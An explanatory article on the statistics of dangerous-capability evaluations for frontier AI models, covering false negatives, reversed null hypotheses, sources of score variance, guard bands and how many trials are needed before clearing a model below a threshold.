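# False negatives in AI capability evaluations: when a below-threshold result justifies clearing a model

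## What it means to clear a model below a capability threshold

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when the testers help it do its best. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release, in the few areas where they think a very capable model could contribute to large-scale harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that a model does largely on its own. If the model can do enough to be dangerous, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back; otherwise, it may release the model with lighter protection. Clearing a model means deciding to treat it as below the threshold for dangerous capability, and that decision can be wrong.

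A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer's published policy, called a safety framework, calls for stronger safeguards or a different decision. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could open new ones. OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, but this commitment does not apply to models below High.

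A clearance applies only to one threshold in one area. In the announcement that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI described its GPT-5.6 models as "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability" but said they fell short of the Critical threshold. It still applied several layers of safeguards to them.

Developers can reach a below-threshold verdict in several ways. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, the method that takes the fewest resources is to compare the new model with an older one that the company already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, the company can infer that it is safe too. A more direct method is to test for a specific skill that experts believe novices lack and would need to make a weapon, such as practical laboratory technique. The method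 that takes the most resources is to simulate a large part of the threat, for example by having novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the whole sequence of steps, some with the model and some without.

### From a score to a verdict

Evaluators cannot directly observe whether a model is above a dangerous-capability threshold, so they measure its performance on proxy tasks and infer the capability from the results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example that evaluators cannot watch whether an amateur manages to build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesizing a pathogen. Evaluators also need to put a number on the threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) uses a running example in which the threshold is the ability to write code that spreads through a network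 and does damage 10% of the time. It recommends that everyone agree on the threshold while designing the test, because disagreement about it does much more harm once the scores are in.

In a hypothetical example, a company tests a model called Heron on 20 network-intrusion tasks. Before the test, it decides that a model able to complete 10% of such tasks would be dangerous. Heron completes one of the 20, or 5%, which is below the threshold, so the company is inclined to clear it.

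But the 20 tasks are only a sample of the intrusion tasks Heron might face, and with another 20 it might have completed none, or four. The company wants to know Heron's true success rate but has only the score. That true rate may be above or below the threshold, and the company may or may not clear the model, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Model is truly below the threshold | Model is truly at or above the threshold |
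|---|---|---|
| **Judged below (cleared)** | Correct clearance | False negative: a missed capability |
| **Judged at or above** | False positive: a false alarm | Correct detection |

The sensitivity of a test is the share of models with the capability that the test correctly identifies, so it depends only on the right-hand column. A test with a sensitivity of 80% misses one such model in five. Statistical power, a closely related idea from hypothesis testing, is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists. When the effect is "this model is above the threshold", power and sensitivity are the same number.

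The words "of a stated size" matter because a test is more likely to detect a model far above the threshold than one barely above it. The test's sensitivity is therefore a curve, with a value for each true level of capability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models dangerous capability testing with a curve of this kind, and uses it to work out how likely evaluators are to miss a system that has crossed a threshold and how far AI will have progressed before they notice.

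The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faces the same problem when it decides from a limited number of samples whether a site or discharge is under a legal limit. Its guidance on planning data collection (EPA, 2006) gives an example in which the limit for a contaminant is 100 parts per million. The planners decide that missing a true level between 100 and 120 would do little harm, so they don't cap the chance of that error. The EPA calls this range the gray region. At 120 the planners accept a 10% chance of a miss, and at 160 only 5%. A developer could plan a capability evaluation the same way, by writing down how far above the threshold a model would have to be before missing it became intolerable.

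### The null hypothesis decides which error has a limit

A significance test starts from a default claim, the null hypothesis, which the analyst rejects only if the data would be very surprising if it were true. Before collecting data, the analyst decides how often they are willing to reject the null when it is true, which is called a Type I error. By convention this rate is usually 5%. A Type II error is failing to reject a null that is false.

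The definitions of Type I and Type II errors don't involve danger. Whether a missed capability is Type I or Type II depends only on which claim the analyst took as the default, and this often causes confusion.

Suppose the company's null hypothesis is that Heron is below the threshold, following the usual practice of presuming a capability is absent until the data show otherwise. A false alarm is then a Type I error, whose probability the company has capped at 5%. A missed capability is a Type II error, which the cap does not limit. Its probability depends on how many tasks the company ran, how noisy they were and how far above the threshold Heron really is. It could be 10% or 80%, and the company will not know which unless it calculates the test's power. Running fewer tasks makes significant evidence of the capability harder to find, so Heron passes more often, and a company that wants to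 clear it has an incentive to test it less.

If the company reverses the null hypothesis, the default claim becomes "Heron is at or above the threshold". Heron then stays uncleared until the company produces data that would be surprising if that claim were true. Clearing a dangerous model is now the Type I error, and the company caps its probability in advance. The Type II error is now failing to clear a harmless model.

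| Null hypothesis | A missed capability is a | The significance level caps | A small, noisy test tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Below the threshold" (ordinary) | Type II error | False alarms | Clear the model |
| "At or above the threshold" (reversed) | Type I error | Missed capabilities | Leave the model uncleared |

Power also changes meaning under the reversed null, where a powerful test is one that usually clears a model that is truly below the threshold. Sensitivity means the same thing under either null, because it is defined only by the truth and the verdict. "Type II error" without further comment normally means a missed capability, because writers usually assume the ordinary null.

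Statisticians working on AI have begun to use the reversed form. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for certifying that a language model's failure rate is below a set tolerance. Their null hypothesis is that the rate is at or above that tolerance. They cap the chance of certifying an unreliable model, and they describe the Type II error as the risk of needlessly withholding a safe and useful one. They study bad outputs rather than dangerous skills, but the same logic applies to both. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply it directly to capabilities. They derive when an evaluator may conclude that the true success rate is below a safety threshold, given the number of independent trials and successes. They also reexamined published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of a missing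 capability rested on tests too weak to support the policy claims attached to them.

Equivalently, the analyst can compute an upper confidence bound, which is the highest capability rate consistent with the data at a stated error rate, and clear the model only if that bound is below the threshold.

Environmental regulators choose the null hypothesis as a matter of policy, and their choices differ. EPA (2006), a companion guide for data reviewers, describes the choice as a trade-off between "proof of hazard" and "proof of safety". In EPA's wastewater toxicity program, the null is that the effluent is not toxic, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to show a hazard. For radioactive sites due for release, the null is that contamination still exceeds the limit. For brownfields, which are disused industrial plots that someone wants to build on, the null is likely to be that "the site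 is too dirty for the reuse scenario", because letting people move onto contaminated land is the worse mistake.

A company that only compares Heron's score of one in twenty with its line of one in ten has done none of this. Under the EPA's planning guidance, someone who compares an average with a limit and ignores the variability of the data is not performing a hypothesis test and has set no limit on either error.

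### Two findings that sound alike

Heron's result has an odd feature. Under the ordinary null, one success in 20 is nowhere near enough to show that the model is above the line. Under the reversed null, it is also not enough to show that the model is below it. A model right at the threshold would produce a score that low quite often. So the company can truthfully report "no significant evidence of the capability", and a critic can truthfully answer that there is no significant evidence of its absence either. (Absence here means a rate below the threshold. It does not mean zero.)

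The two findings are often confused, and not just in AI. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, says that around half of research papers misreport a non-significant result as showing no effect. Such a result could mean that there is no effect or that the study was too weak to find one. *Statistical significance and its critics* makes the point in terms of error rates, noting that a rule that let people infer the null from a non-significant result would have a high Type II error probability. The EPA's reviewers' guide notes that even a p-value as high as 0.80 does not show that the null is true.

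Halsey's remedy is the equivalence test. The researcher first decides how large an effect would have to be to matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything that large. His example compares the heart rates of red deer when walking and when rutting, and treats a difference of less than 10 beats a minute as meaningless. In one invented data set, the tests reject both a difference above 10 and a difference below minus 10, so the researcher can conclude that there is no meaningful difference. In another, the tests cannot reject a difference below minus 10, so the researcher needs more data. With an ordinary test, the result would have been "no significant difference", which would have encouraged many readers to stop there. Clearing a model requires only the test for the upper limit, because it doesn't matter how far below the threshold the model's capability is.

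Some researchers doubt that any such test can support a clearance. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a success proves a capability is present, but a failure is not strong evidence that it is absent, because evaluators have no principled way of knowing whether they got the best out of the model. On their view, evaluations give lower bounds on capability and never upper ones. This conflicts with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi less than it seems to, because the two papers mostly address different steps. The statistical test can put an upper bound on how often Heron succeeds at tasks like these, with these prompts and tools. Barnett and Thiergart object to the next step, which is inferring from that rate what Heron could do for someone who prompts it better. A reversed null doesn't support that inference. It has the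 more limited benefit, which the ordinary test lacks, of stopping a company from clearing a model merely because the company ran too few tasks.

### What each error costs

If the company wrongly clears Heron, it releases the model without safeguards that its own framework would have required. Outsiders may find the capability before the company does, and if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot take them back. If a developer clears new models by comparing them with old ones, Heron's successors can also be wrongly cleared because they are no worse than Heron.

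A false alarm does less dramatic harm, but the harm is not small. The skills that frameworks track are also useful, and OpenAI expects some of the most transformative benefits of AI to come from science, engineering and research, including from the capabilities it monitors for danger. Safeguards on a harmless model hinder people such as security staff looking for holes in their own networks. OpenAI said of its GPT-5.6 preview that it wanted to learn whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. False alarms can also delay releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that stricter requirements slow the company's releases, and that it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet the company's safety standards. That decision was not about a capability threshold, but a false alarm can cause the same kind of delay without any benefit. False alarms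 also take up safety teams' limited time. Similarly, the EPA lists the diversion of resources from more urgent problems among the consequences of cleaning up a site that was already clean.

Most writers on the subject think that missing a harmful capability is worse than raising a false alarm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) say so in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* for experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harm, and want such studies to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that missing a harmful capability has greater consequences, but compares this only with the burden of further testing. A missed capability is clearly worse than that burden. Whether it is worse than withholding a useful model for a year is less obvious, and depends on how bad the harm would be and what other protections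 remain.

How much harm a false alarm does depends a good deal on what the company does next. It can tolerate many false alarms if a worrying score only leads to a longer test, but fewer if the score leads to heavy restrictions. Some verdicts fall between the two rows of the table. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google, in its safety summary for that model, could not rule out various thresholds. A developer that applies the stronger safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a threshold is using the reversed null in practice, even if it runs no formal test.

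None of this determines what the error rates should be. The EPA warns against choosing limits by habit, and gives as an example of an arbitrary choice the common pair of 5% for rejecting a true null and 20% for keeping a false one. If the null is the ordinary one, that the model is below the threshold, this pair lets a company's limit for missed capabilities be four times its limit for false alarms, which is backwards for anyone who thinks a missed capability is worse. The agency suggests starting from 1% for both errors and writing down the reasons for anything looser. With only 20 tasks and a threshold of one in ten, Heron could not be cleared under the 1% limits even if it scored zero.

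## Why a repeatable test can still be imprecise

The simplest way for the company to check Heron's score of one in 20 is to run the same 20 tasks again. If Heron completes exactly one task every time, that shows only that luck within a run had little effect on the score, because each rerun uses the same tasks, prompt and grading program. Heron might have done much better on 20 other intrusion tasks, and rerunning the original 20 can't show whether it would have.

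### What the measurement standards mean by precision

The International Vocabulary of Metrology, the standard dictionary of measurement science, defines precision as how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree under specified conditions (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, *2.15 measurement precision*). A claim that a test is precise therefore means little until the tester says what varied between the measurements.

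ISO's standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) describes two extremes in the conditions for measuring precision. Repeatability is precision when nothing is deliberately changed, so the same operator uses the same method and equipment in the same place within a short time. Reproducibility is precision when different operators in different places use different equipment. Under intermediate conditions, some of these factors vary and others stay fixed. JCGM recommends that a specification of reproducibility list which conditions changed and which did not.

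Precision concerns only random error, so results can agree closely with one another and all be wrong. Trueness is how closely the average of many results agrees with the true value. It is usually measured by bias, the systematic difference between the two. ISO uses "accuracy" for trueness and precision together.

A capability evaluation measures the model, and the tasks are part of the measuring instrument. Rerunning the same tasks with the same prompt, grader and servers checks repeatability. Replacing the tasks with others of the same kind is an intermediate condition. Having a separate team write its own tasks, prompts and grading program comes close to checking reproducibility. A test can therefore be perfectly repeatable and still be imprecise when the tasks vary.

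Some people who write about AI use "precision" for how consistently a model answers the same question. That is a property of the model, whereas precision in the metrological sense is a property of the measurement. A clearer word for the model's property is "consistency", which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses for whether an agent behaves the same way when someone runs it several times under the same conditions. (Machine learning also has an unrelated "precision", the share of a classifier's positive calls that are correct.)

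### Which part of the variance shrinks

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and it is convenient here because the variances of independent sources of error add up. Suppose the company runs N tasks under K different set-ups, with R runs of each task in each set-up, and averages all the results. Then, if the tasks are independent of each other:

variance of the score = (set-up variance ÷ K) + (task variance ÷ N) + (run variance ÷ (K × N × R))

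Run variance comes from chance within a single task. If a model completes a task with probability p, its run variance on that task is p(1 − p), which is zero if the model always succeeds or always fails and largest when p is one half. The formula uses the average of these run variances over tasks. Task variance is how much p differs from one task to another. Set-up variance is how much the model's average over all such tasks would change if the company switched to another reasonable prompt, grader or computing environment.

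The task and run terms follow *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which covers one set-up at a time. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* adds terms for graders in the same way, and the set-up term here extends the idea to prompts and infrastructure. A fuller formula would also include a term for tasks that are easier under some set-ups than others. That term shrinks as K × N grows.

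| What the company adds | Set-up part | Task part | Run part |
|---|---|---|---|
| More runs of the same tasks | No change | No change | Shrinks |
| More tasks | No change | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| More set-ups | Shrinks | No change | Shrinks |

Adding runs is usually easiest, but it reduces only one source of imprecision. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the right fix depends on which source is largest, and that adding test items does not help if the problem is disagreement among graders.

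Set-up variance is easy to overlook because many evaluations use a single set-up. K is then 1, so all of the set-up variance remains in the score, and evaluators cannot estimate its size from the data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft guidance on benchmarks, which Princeton University was responding to, lists two additive sources of variation, the sampling of model outputs and the sampling of test items. It acknowledges that an analysis may not account for prompt format or the task environment. Within one set-up, an unlucky prompt acts like a bias because it shifts every result in the same direction. Its effect shows up as variance only when someone tries other prompts.

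*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) shows how large such an effect can be in AI graders. Zhu and Zhang had a model read partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems and answer A or B to indicate whether the final answer would be correct. They used the probabilities of the two letters to rank four candidate solutions to each problem. When they swapped the meanings of A and B, the ranking tended to reverse. The median rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.63. Rerunning the test with the letters fixed would not have revealed the problem. In the next version, they asked every question both ways and averaged the answers, in effect using two set-ups.

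### The same ten tasks every time

Suppose the company tests another model, Kestrel, on 50 tasks that each require it to find and exploit a software flaw. The threshold is a 30% success rate on tasks of this kind. Kestrel completes ten of the 50, or 20%, and completes the same ten on every rerun.

Kestrel's run variance is zero, so the test is perfectly repeatable. But if the 50 tasks are a random draw from a large collection, the 95% confidence interval for Kestrel's success rate on the whole collection is about 10% to 34%, which includes the threshold. A model with a true rate of exactly 30% would complete ten or fewer of 50 such tasks about 8% of the time, simply because of which tasks the company happened to pick.

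A hundred runs would give the company 5,000 attempts with 1,000 successes. An analyst who treated these as 5,000 independent results would calculate an interval of about 19% to 21% and conclude that Kestrel was safely below the threshold. That interval would be too narrow, because the analyst could have predicted every later result from the first run.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which correlation between results inflates the variance of their average. Zhou and colleagues give it as 1 + (R − 1)ρ for R runs of each task, where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. Kestrel's ρ is 1, so the design effect for 100 runs is 100. Dividing the 5,000 results by 100 gives an effective sample size of 50, so the interval is as wide as it was after one run.

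A model might instead have a 20% chance of solving each of the 50 tasks, independently on every attempt. After one run, its score would have the same standard deviation as Kestrel's, about 5.7 percentage points. After a hundred runs, the standard deviation of its average score would be about 0.6 points. Reruns therefore help most when the model is erratic, and not at all when it is perfectly consistent. Someone deploying the model would still prefer consistency. According to Princeton University, targeted fixes are possible when an agent always fails the same tasks, but not when it fails different tasks on each run.

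A threshold for dangerous capability is normally about what a model could do in the world, and an attacker will not choose targets from the company's list of 50 tasks. The relevant success rate is therefore Kestrel's rate on the larger collection of tasks. If the safety framework instead defined its threshold as a score on those exact 50 tasks, the task variance would drop out and Kestrel's rate would be 20% with no sampling error. The interval for the larger collection is only as good as the assumption that the 50 tasks are a random sample from it. Test authors rarely draw tasks at random, and Zhou and colleagues call the assumption an idealization in their own study.

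### Fifty tasks that are worth seventeen

The 50 tasks may also resemble one another. Good tasks take a lot of work to write, so an author might think of ten kinds of flaw and plant each in five programs. A model that can exploit a flaw in one program is likely to manage it in the other four, so each family of five provides less information than five unrelated tasks.

The design effect is calculated as before, using the number of tasks in a family instead of the number of runs. If the correlation between tasks in a family is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The effective sample is 50 divided by 3, or about 17 tasks. Kestrel's score is still 20%, but its 95% interval widens from about 10–34% to roughly 5–46%.

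Writing more versions of the same ten flaws would help very little, because at this correlation ten families can never be worth more than 20 independent tasks. If the author had instead spread the 50 tasks over 25 kinds of flaw, with two programs for each, the effective sample would have been about 33. A company that reports only the number of tasks therefore omits how many distinct families there are and how closely results agree within them, both of which a reader needs to judge the score.

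### How much scores move in practice

Zhou and colleagues measured how much the choice of tasks and the variation between runs each contribute to imprecision in code-writing tests. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from the programming exercise website LeetCode, using two prompts and five runs for each, and submitted all 15,840 programs to the site's automatic judge. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so repetition could average out little randomness. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most erratic one.

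They also calculated that pooling five runs as if they were independent made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for the 99 problems themselves. With correct intervals, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs on the leaderboard.

Running each task several times can be worthwhile when tasks are expensive to write and check. If new tasks cost nothing, the best use of a fixed budget is to run as many tasks as possible once each. In the LeetCode data, the break-even point came when a new problem cost about 3.5 times as much as one model attempt. Two or three runs per task also let the evaluator estimate how large the run and task parts are, which is impossible with a single run. Many dangerous-capability tasks take experts days to build, so a few repeats of each are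 probably worthwhile.

The small effect of reruns also depends on the kind of test. Each LeetCode attempt was a single answer, sampled at a low temperature of 0.3 (temperature controls how random a model's output is), and an automatic judge ran the code. Tests of agents, which take many steps and use tools, can be far less repeatable. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran one model 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require outside software tools. They changed nothing between runs, but the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

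If the threshold had been 65% on these tasks, the model's average would have been above it. But a company that ran the test once would have had about a one in five chance of a false negative, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Rerunning the test helps here, because averaging 23 runs reduces the error from run-to-run variation to about 1.1 points, although the uncertainty from the choice of tasks remains.

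Part of the variation came from the grader. On every run, a language model wrote a new list of criteria for each task, and a language model then judged the agent's work against that list. The same work could pass under one list and fail under another. Vaghasiya and colleagues did not grade a fixed set of transcripts repeatedly, so they could not separate the grader's share of the variation from the agent's.

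If each of the 95 tasks independently had a 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points, which is the most that randomness acting on each task separately can produce. The measured standard deviation was slightly higher, at 5.4 points. With only 23 runs, the excess could be chance. It could also mean that something affected many tasks together within a run, such as a slow or broken tool server, in which case the formula's assumption of independent tasks would be too optimistic.

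### When the score holds and the conclusion moves

A developer acts on how a score compares with a threshold or with an older model's score, and that comparison can be less stable than the score itself.

Zhu and Zhang found an extreme case in the version of their experiment that averaged over both labelings. Before collecting data, they required that the probabilities move by a median of no more than 0.03 on a repeat and that the median rank correlation be at least 0.90. The probabilities moved by only 0.007, but the rank correlation was 0.40. The four candidate solutions were usually almost tied, with a median gap between the closest two of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, millions of times smaller than the noise. In about 84% of the groups, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so there was no correct order to find. Zhu and Zhang also simulated a version that averaged many more samples,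 but even with 748,000 calls to the model, it met the ranking requirement in none of 500 attempts.

A company may clear a new model because it scores no higher than an old one. If the two models are nearly equal, their order can flip between runs even though both scores barely change. Similarly, a model whose true score is very close to a threshold can score above it in one run and below it in the next. Even when the noise is small, the company has to compare it with the gap between the two models' scores, or between the model's score and the threshold.

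How repeatable a test appears also depends on the statistic used. In a separate test, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 ranking requests to a hosted model and repeated them unchanged at least a day later. The full ranking of ten candidates matched in 78% of cases, the top candidate matched in 95%, and 98.6% of pairs of candidates kept the same order. Someone who chose the measure after seeing these results could report either a failure or almost perfect stability. Zhu and Zhang had committed in advance to requiring 99% agreement on the full ranking, so they reported a failure. Later replays within one day agreed no better than replays across days, which suggests that the disagreement came from ordinary variation in the service and not an overnight change to the model. When they ran a model on their own server, heavy traffic increased disagreement more than eightfold. Sending identical requests to the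 same model name may therefore not repeat the test under identical conditions.

A rerun can also give the same verdict while the figure behind it changes. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) studied language models that add readable names to code recovered from compiled programs. One experiment scrambled the variable names in the input to see whether the model's suggestions got worse, and found no detectable change. Such a null result is only as informative as its detection bound, the smallest effect that the study had an 80% chance of detecting. After accidentally losing some result files, Asjad repeated 128 model calls with byte-identical inputs. The verdict on every preregistered hypothesis stayed the same, but the detection bound rose 44%, from 0.039 to 0.056.

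The matching verdicts are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because none was a confirmation. They were "undecided", "refuted" or "untestable", and an undecided result is easy to reproduce. The change in the bound matters more for clearance, which depends on ruling out a capability above some level. If the smallest effect that mattered had been 0.05, the first run would have had enough power to detect it, but the second would not. Asjad therefore claimed only the looser bound, even though a later, larger sample gave 0.047, because that tighter figure came from a single run.

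### What a stable low score supports

When a company reports that a below-threshold score was stable, how much that adds depends on what it varied.

| What stayed stable | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The score, on reruns of the same tasks | Luck within a run did not cause the low score | Whether other tasks would give a higher score |
| The score, on new tasks of the same kind | The model's success rate on such tasks is low under this set-up | Whether another prompt, grader or environment would raise it |
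| The score, under several set-ups | The result does not depend on one prompt or grader | Whether all the set-ups share a fault |
| The verdict, but not the exact score | The variation was too small to carry the score across the threshold | Whether conditions that nobody varied would carry it across |

Reruns can also reveal a danger that isn't visible in the average score. Kestrel, which always completes the same ten tasks, and the erratic model, which has a 20% chance on every task, both average 20%. But an attacker who can try each task ten times would succeed on about 89% of the tasks with the erratic model and only 20% with Kestrel. If a threat allows repeated attempts, the company should look at the results for each task as well as the overall score.

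Stable scores are least informative when the tasks are far too hard. A model that fails every task scores zero on every run, with no variance between runs. A much more capable model that is still not quite good enough to complete any of the tasks gets the same result. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same problem at the other end of the scale: a benchmark that leading models have mastered can no longer distinguish between them. To find out how close a model is to a threshold, the company needs tasks that models near the threshold sometimes complete.

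None of these checks measures trueness. If every prompt in the test brings out less than the model can do, the scores will be consistent but too low. Graders can cause the same error. Vaghasiya and colleagues found a case in another tool-use benchmark, τ²-Bench, in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent made all the right changes and gave the correct answer, $708. The automatic check failed it, and would fail the same answer on every rerun, because it required the reply to contain "1628", a total that included the canceled flights.

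## How many trials a clearance needs

Suppose a company tests a new model, Osprey, on 20 network-intrusion tasks. The tasks are a random sample of those that matter, none resembles another, and the set-up is good, so the problems of the previous section are solved. The threshold is a 20% success rate, and Osprey completes three tasks, or 15%.

The company could apply either of two rules. Under the score rule, it clears a model whose score is below the threshold, so any model that completes three or fewer tasks passes. Under the bound rule, it clears a model only if the upper confidence bound is below the threshold. Osprey passes the score rule but fails the bound rule at a 5% error rate, because three successes in 20 are consistent with a true success rate as high as 34%, well above the threshold.

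### What each rule lets through

A model with a true success rate of p completes exactly k of n independent tasks with probability C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from n. The chance that the company clears the model is the sum of these probabilities over all passing scores.

| True success rate | Cleared under the score rule (0 to 3 of 20) | Cleared under the bound rule (0 of 20) |
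|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 36% |
| 10% | 87% | 12% |
| 20% (the threshold) | 41% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 11% | 0.08% |

Under the score rule, a model exactly at the threshold has a 41% chance of being cleared, and a model at 30% has an 11% chance. The bound rule almost eliminates these errors, but it clears a model at 5%, which is far below the threshold, only 36% of the time.

The bound rule is stricter here than the company asked for, because scores can only change by whole tasks. Clearing models with one success as well as none would raise the company's chance of clearing a model at the threshold from 1.2% to 6.9%, which is over the 5% limit.

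With more tasks, the score rule is less likely to pass a model well above the threshold. With 200 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 30% would pass less than once in a thousand tests. But a model exactly at the 20% threshold would still pass about 47% of the time. Jiang and Yang (2026) proved a general version of this for manufacturing in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*. Factories often approve a production process when an index of how well its output stays within specification is at least 1.33, and they estimate that index from 20 to 50 parts. If the true index is exactly 1.33, the chance of approval approaches one half as the sample grows. A larger sample narrows the range of true values for which the decision is close to a coin toss, but the width of that range is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many parts.

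### Guard bands

Laboratories that test products against legal limits face the same choice. The standard guide, *Evaluation of measurement data* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2012), calls the score rule "simple acceptance". An item that measures exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of really being over it, so accepting such items carries a large risk.

To reduce the risk, the laboratory can set a stricter limit for the measured value than the law sets for the true one. The gap between the two limits is called a guard band. For example, UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the United Kingdom's accreditation service, describes a product that must be stored at no more than 4 °C, which the laboratory passes only if the measured temperature is no higher than 4 °C minus the measurement uncertainty. The band is often twice as wide as the standard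 uncertainty. According to OIML's guide, this leaves at most a 2.3% chance that an accepted item is over the limit, if the errors follow a bell curve.

The bound rule creates a guard band for success rates, a gap between the highest passing score and the 20% threshold. With 20 tasks, the highest passing score is zero, so the band covers the whole range from 0% to 20%. The highest passing score rises to four (9%) with 44 tasks and 30 (15%) with 200. The error rate stays below 5% throughout, and the narrower band lets the company clear more of the models whose true success rates are below the threshold.

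Laboratories can use simple acceptance if they have first agreed on a limit for the uncertainty. UKAS calls the decision "worthless" if nobody considers the uncertainty at any stage. OIML's guide describes checks on measuring instruments in which twice the standard uncertainty may be no more than a third of the largest permitted error. Meeting a similar limit on Osprey's test, with twice the standard uncertainty no more than a third of the 20% threshold, would take about 144 tasks.

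Guard bands can also protect the party being tested. In another of OIML's examples, police want to be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. Their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, so where the limit is 100 km/h they issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. The ordinary null hypothesis, that the model is below the threshold, protects Osprey in the same way. With 20 tasks and a 5% limit on false alarms, the company would declare a model above the threshold only if the model completed eight or more.

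Scores from one to seven therefore support neither conclusion. *Confirming the Null* (Dale, 2023) presents a theory of testing that allows for this third result. The data confirm a hypothesis if the whole confidence interval lies inside it, reject it if the whole interval lies outside, and are otherwise inconclusive. Laboratories can also use three outcomes, and one of UKAS's sample rules has "pass", "fail" and "retest". Osprey scored three out of 20, so it needs a retest.

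How strict the rule should be depends on how bad each error is. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), another study of manufacturing, derives an acceptable risk of 1/(1 + λ), where a false acceptance is λ times as bad as a false rejection. A 5% limit therefore fits a company that thinks a missed capability is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 1% limit fits a ratio of 99. A ratio of 999 gives a limit of 0.1%, and Osprey's successor would then need to fail 31 tasks in a row to pass. The formula uses no information about the item except the measurement, so a company with other evidence about the model should take that into account too.

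### Exact bounds and the rule of three

The usual exact bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For k successes in n trials, it is the success rate U at which a score of k or lower would have a probability of exactly α, the chosen error rate:

P(k or fewer successes in n trials, if the true rate is U) = α

A computer usually has to solve this, but with zero successes it simplifies to (1 − U)^n = α, which gives

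U = 1 − α^(1/n)

With zero successes in 20 tasks and a 5% error rate, U is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. With one success, U is 21.6%, just over Osprey's threshold. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) points out that clearing a model after zero successes is the simplest case of an exact one-sided test of the reversed null.

A quick approximation of the 95% bound after zero successes is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This "rule of three" gives 15% for 20 tasks, which is slightly higher and therefore more cautious than the exact figure. The approximation gets more accurate as n grows.

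| Success rate to exclude at 5% error | Trials needed with no successes |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Heron, whose threshold was 10%, would have needed at least 29 tasks even at 5% error.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made the rule of three well known in medicine in 1983. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) says their main point was that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. Dale's theory leads to the stronger conclusion that no finite amount of data can confirm that a rate is exactly zero, because the confidence interval always includes some rates above zero. A company can show that a capability is rarer than some stated level, but it has to choose the level.

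In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) applied the bound rule to numbers that match the Osprey example. In their simulator, an evaluator looks for faults in the components of an automated policy, and they measured how often it reports a fault that isn't there. Before the test, they decided to accept a false-alarm rate of up to 20%. The evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components, so the upper bound was 13.9% and it passed. One false alarm would have made it fail. They also had 54 finer-grained results without a false alarm, which would have given a bound of 5.4%, but they based the verdict on the 20 components because all 54 results came from them.

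### Power for a named level of capability

Under the bound rule, power is the chance of clearing a harmless model. That chance depends on the model's true success rate, so a claim of 90% power is incomplete unless the company states the rate it assumes. For each number of permitted successes, the table gives the fewest trials that keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model at the 20% threshold under 5%.

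| Successes allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of clearing a model at 5% | Chance of clearing a model at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 49% | 23% |
| 1 | 22 | 70% | 34% |
| 2 | 30 | 81% | 41% |
| 3 | 37 | 89% | 49% |
| 4 | 44 | 93% | 55% |

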